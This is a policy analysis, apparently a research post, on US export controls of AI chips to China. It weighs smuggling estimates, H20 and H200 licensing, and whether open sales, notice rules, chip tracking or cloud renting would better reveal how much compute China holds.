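The distrust, by contrast, is clearly a response to American policy, since Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months. Triolo adds that Beijing reacted badly when American officials talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In that case, Beijing was objecting to how Washington justified a sale. The claim that Chinese companies can manage without American chips is the weakest of the four. Brookings cites DeepSeek's V4 model, which was optimised for Huawei's chips, but Unemployment Labs later found strong evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells to train it.

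The dates suggest that American policy at least led China to impose its limits sooner. Beijing let companies buy about $18 billion of H20s while Huawei was already selling its Ascend chips, and intervened only after Washington had reversed its policy twice. The Chinese limits are now partly responsible for some of the smuggling, because a Chinese company that wants H200s may need permission from both governments, and buying from a smuggler lets it avoid asking either. The American ban is still the main cause of smuggling of Blackwells, which Epoch AI thinks were about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

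Many of China's restrictions on information would probably exist even if the United States sold AI chips to China freely. The Data Security Law took effect thirteen months before the first AI chip controls. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval, which could stop a Chinese cloud company from answering questions from BIS. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of spying to include obtaining documents and data that bear on national security. China also restricted access to procurement records, reportedly in part because of American research, some of it published before October 2022.

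Even without export controls, ByteDance would not have published a list of its data centres. Companies outside China also keep such information secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI faced no ban on buying chips, yet in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it declined to describe the hardware or the amount of computing used, partly because of competition. Chinese owners do not seem unusually secretive about their machines, since Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers covers a similar share of computing power in China as in the world as a whole.

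These other causes explain why outsiders know so little about who uses Chinese compute better than they explain why outsiders cannot tell how much there is. Smuggling and renting chips abroad account for more than three-quarters of the range in ChinaTalk's estimate of the total. The controls created nearly all of the incentive to smuggle the best chips and much of the incentive to rent them.

### Would open sales restore the view?

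The case for open sales starts with the high price of smuggled chips. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, a smuggler charged $103 million for servers that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. In another, the price was $230 million for servers worth $180 million. Few companies would pay such mark-ups, and give up the warranty, if they could order the same chips from Nvidia. Smuggling would then decline and mostly serve buyers that American law still barred, such as military laboratories, while Nvidia would have records of its sales to the others.

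Repair requests would give Nvidia information that sales records lack. Nvidia told Reuters that it services only authorised products, which it said makes data centres built from smuggled chips inefficient. A lawful owner of thousands of chips would send back broken ones and ask for help with the rest. Those requests could give Nvidia serial numbers, locations and an idea of how many chips had failed. Nvidia can also learn how a customer trains its models, as its work with DeepSeek showed.

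Supporters of sales also want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American software, especially CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. This dependence adds less visibility, because smuggled chips also run CUDA and developers can use it without telling Nvidia where the chips are. Open sales would make it easier for customers to tell Nvidia's engineers what they are building, because they would have no smuggled chips to hide.

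ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of how much open sales could improve the count. Its median for smuggled and rented chips together is about 1.5 million H100e, and its ranges for the two have a combined width of 2.3 million. If analysts could count all those chips as accurately as lawful imports, that width would fall to a little under 600,000. This estimate favors open sales because it assumes that every company renting abroad would have bought chips for use in China instead, although some rent abroad to be near foreign users.

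The case also assumes that Chinese companies would have bought no more chips without the controls than they have now, and this is its main weakness. Before the October 2023 controls, Nvidia got 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue from China and the other restricted destinations. A fifth of the latest quarter's revenue would be about $21.5 billion. At the price of the Blackwells planned for ByteDance in Malaysia, that would buy around 700,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

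Over a year, such purchases would come to 2.8 million H100e. If public estimates were as accurate as ChinaTalk's for past lawful imports, their range would span about a million H100e, not much narrower than Epoch AI's range for smuggling. The percentage error would be far smaller, and officials with access to Nvidia's books could make much more accurate estimates. But the United States would have gained this accuracy by letting China have several times as many chips, which would be unacceptable to someone who wants the count in order to keep China's total low.

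McGuire makes the point about holdings in a debate over lawful H200 sales. In January 2026 he calculated that a million H200s would raise the compute installed in China that year by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. His figure implies a Chinese output of about 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI now expects 880,000 from Huawei. At that output, a million H200s would still more than double the compute installed in China, raising it by about 114 percent.

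Open sales would also do little to identify users, as the H20 showed. Nvidia's support records could fill some of the gap, but officials would have to ask Nvidia for them. Open sales also would not give sellers or American officials any right to inspect chips after delivery. Tang and Tran point out that even the H200 licences are hard to enforce once the chips have been delivered.

Lifting the controls now would probably recover less information than the United States could have kept by never imposing them. In 2022 Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips and Beijing let them buy. By late 2026 Huawei was selling all it could make, and Beijing was restricting purchases of the American chips that Washington had approved. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its outlook for the quarter to January 2027. The companies that pay smugglers for Blackwells would presumably like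 to buy them openly, but Beijing might not let them.

### Between a ban and an open sale

The lightest alternative is to allow the sale and require a notice, but BIS set the threshold for its 2023 notice procedure just above the H20, so H20 sales required no notice. With a slightly lower threshold, BIS could have learned the declared buyers of hundreds of thousands of chips without stopping any sales, in a period when Beijing was letting companies buy them. The notices might have named distributors instead of users, but BIS would still have received more information than it did.

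The H200 licences are the fullest test of allowing chip sales with reporting requirements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released approvals covering roughly 880,000 chips. Nvidia had delivered none of them by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and probably only around 100,000 by October. BIS therefore learned much more about who wanted chips than about the chips in China.

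Beijing's likely objection to revealing customers cannot be the whole explanation, because it had already told companies to avoid the H20 in 2025, before BIS wrote the H200 conditions. A licence with fewer questions might not have led to many more chip sales. But Beijing gave up less by refusing the weaker H20, so it might have accepted H200s on easier terms.

Price may also have pushed buyers toward smuggled chips. The US government takes 25 percent on each H200, while one smuggler charged $230 million for $180 million of servers, a markup of only 28 percent over the manufacturer's price. If Nvidia passes on the whole government charge, a licensed chip may cost little less than a smuggled one, and the licensed buyer also has to answer questions. Limits on quantity also give buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, got permission for less than a tenth of the chips it wanted.

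The two aims of the H200 policy therefore conflict. A licence improves the count of chips in China only if the licensed chips are shipped there, and limits tight enough to keep China's holdings small leave unmet demand that smugglers and foreign data centres can supply. CNAS objected that the rule could let China acquire more than twice as many chips as its own factories were expected to make in 2026. For someone who mainly wants better records, too few chips reached China under the rule.

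Triolo would resolve the conflict in favour of sales. He would restrict only the newest chips, raise the threshold as technology improves, and stop spending money on catching smugglers of older chips such as the A100 and H200. Investigators would have fewer kinds of chip to look for, and Nvidia's accounts would cover more of the Chinese market. But he does not say what his "transparency mechanisms" would require companies to report. If companies did not have to report anything about users, BIS would know as little about the buyers of H200s as it once knew about the buyers of H20s.

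Asia Society would keep the restrictions and check where chips are. It notes that smugglers can defeat paper declarations by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse. It argues that the United States could safely relax licensing for other countries if it could confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi or Singapore had stayed there. The same checks on chips sold to China could show whether they remained at the declared address, but Beijing already distrusts American tracking proposals and is unlikely to accept them.

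Renting avoids the problem of access after delivery, because an American cloud company keeps the chips and can cut off a customer that won't answer questions. At RAND, Egan and Heim proposed renting as an alternative to selling H20s. But Chinese companies may prefer providers that American agencies cannot reach, and an American provider would still have to find out who its customers were. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can approve large rentals case by case, so it could license only data centres that report their Chinese customers. By early December it had not said whether it would do so.
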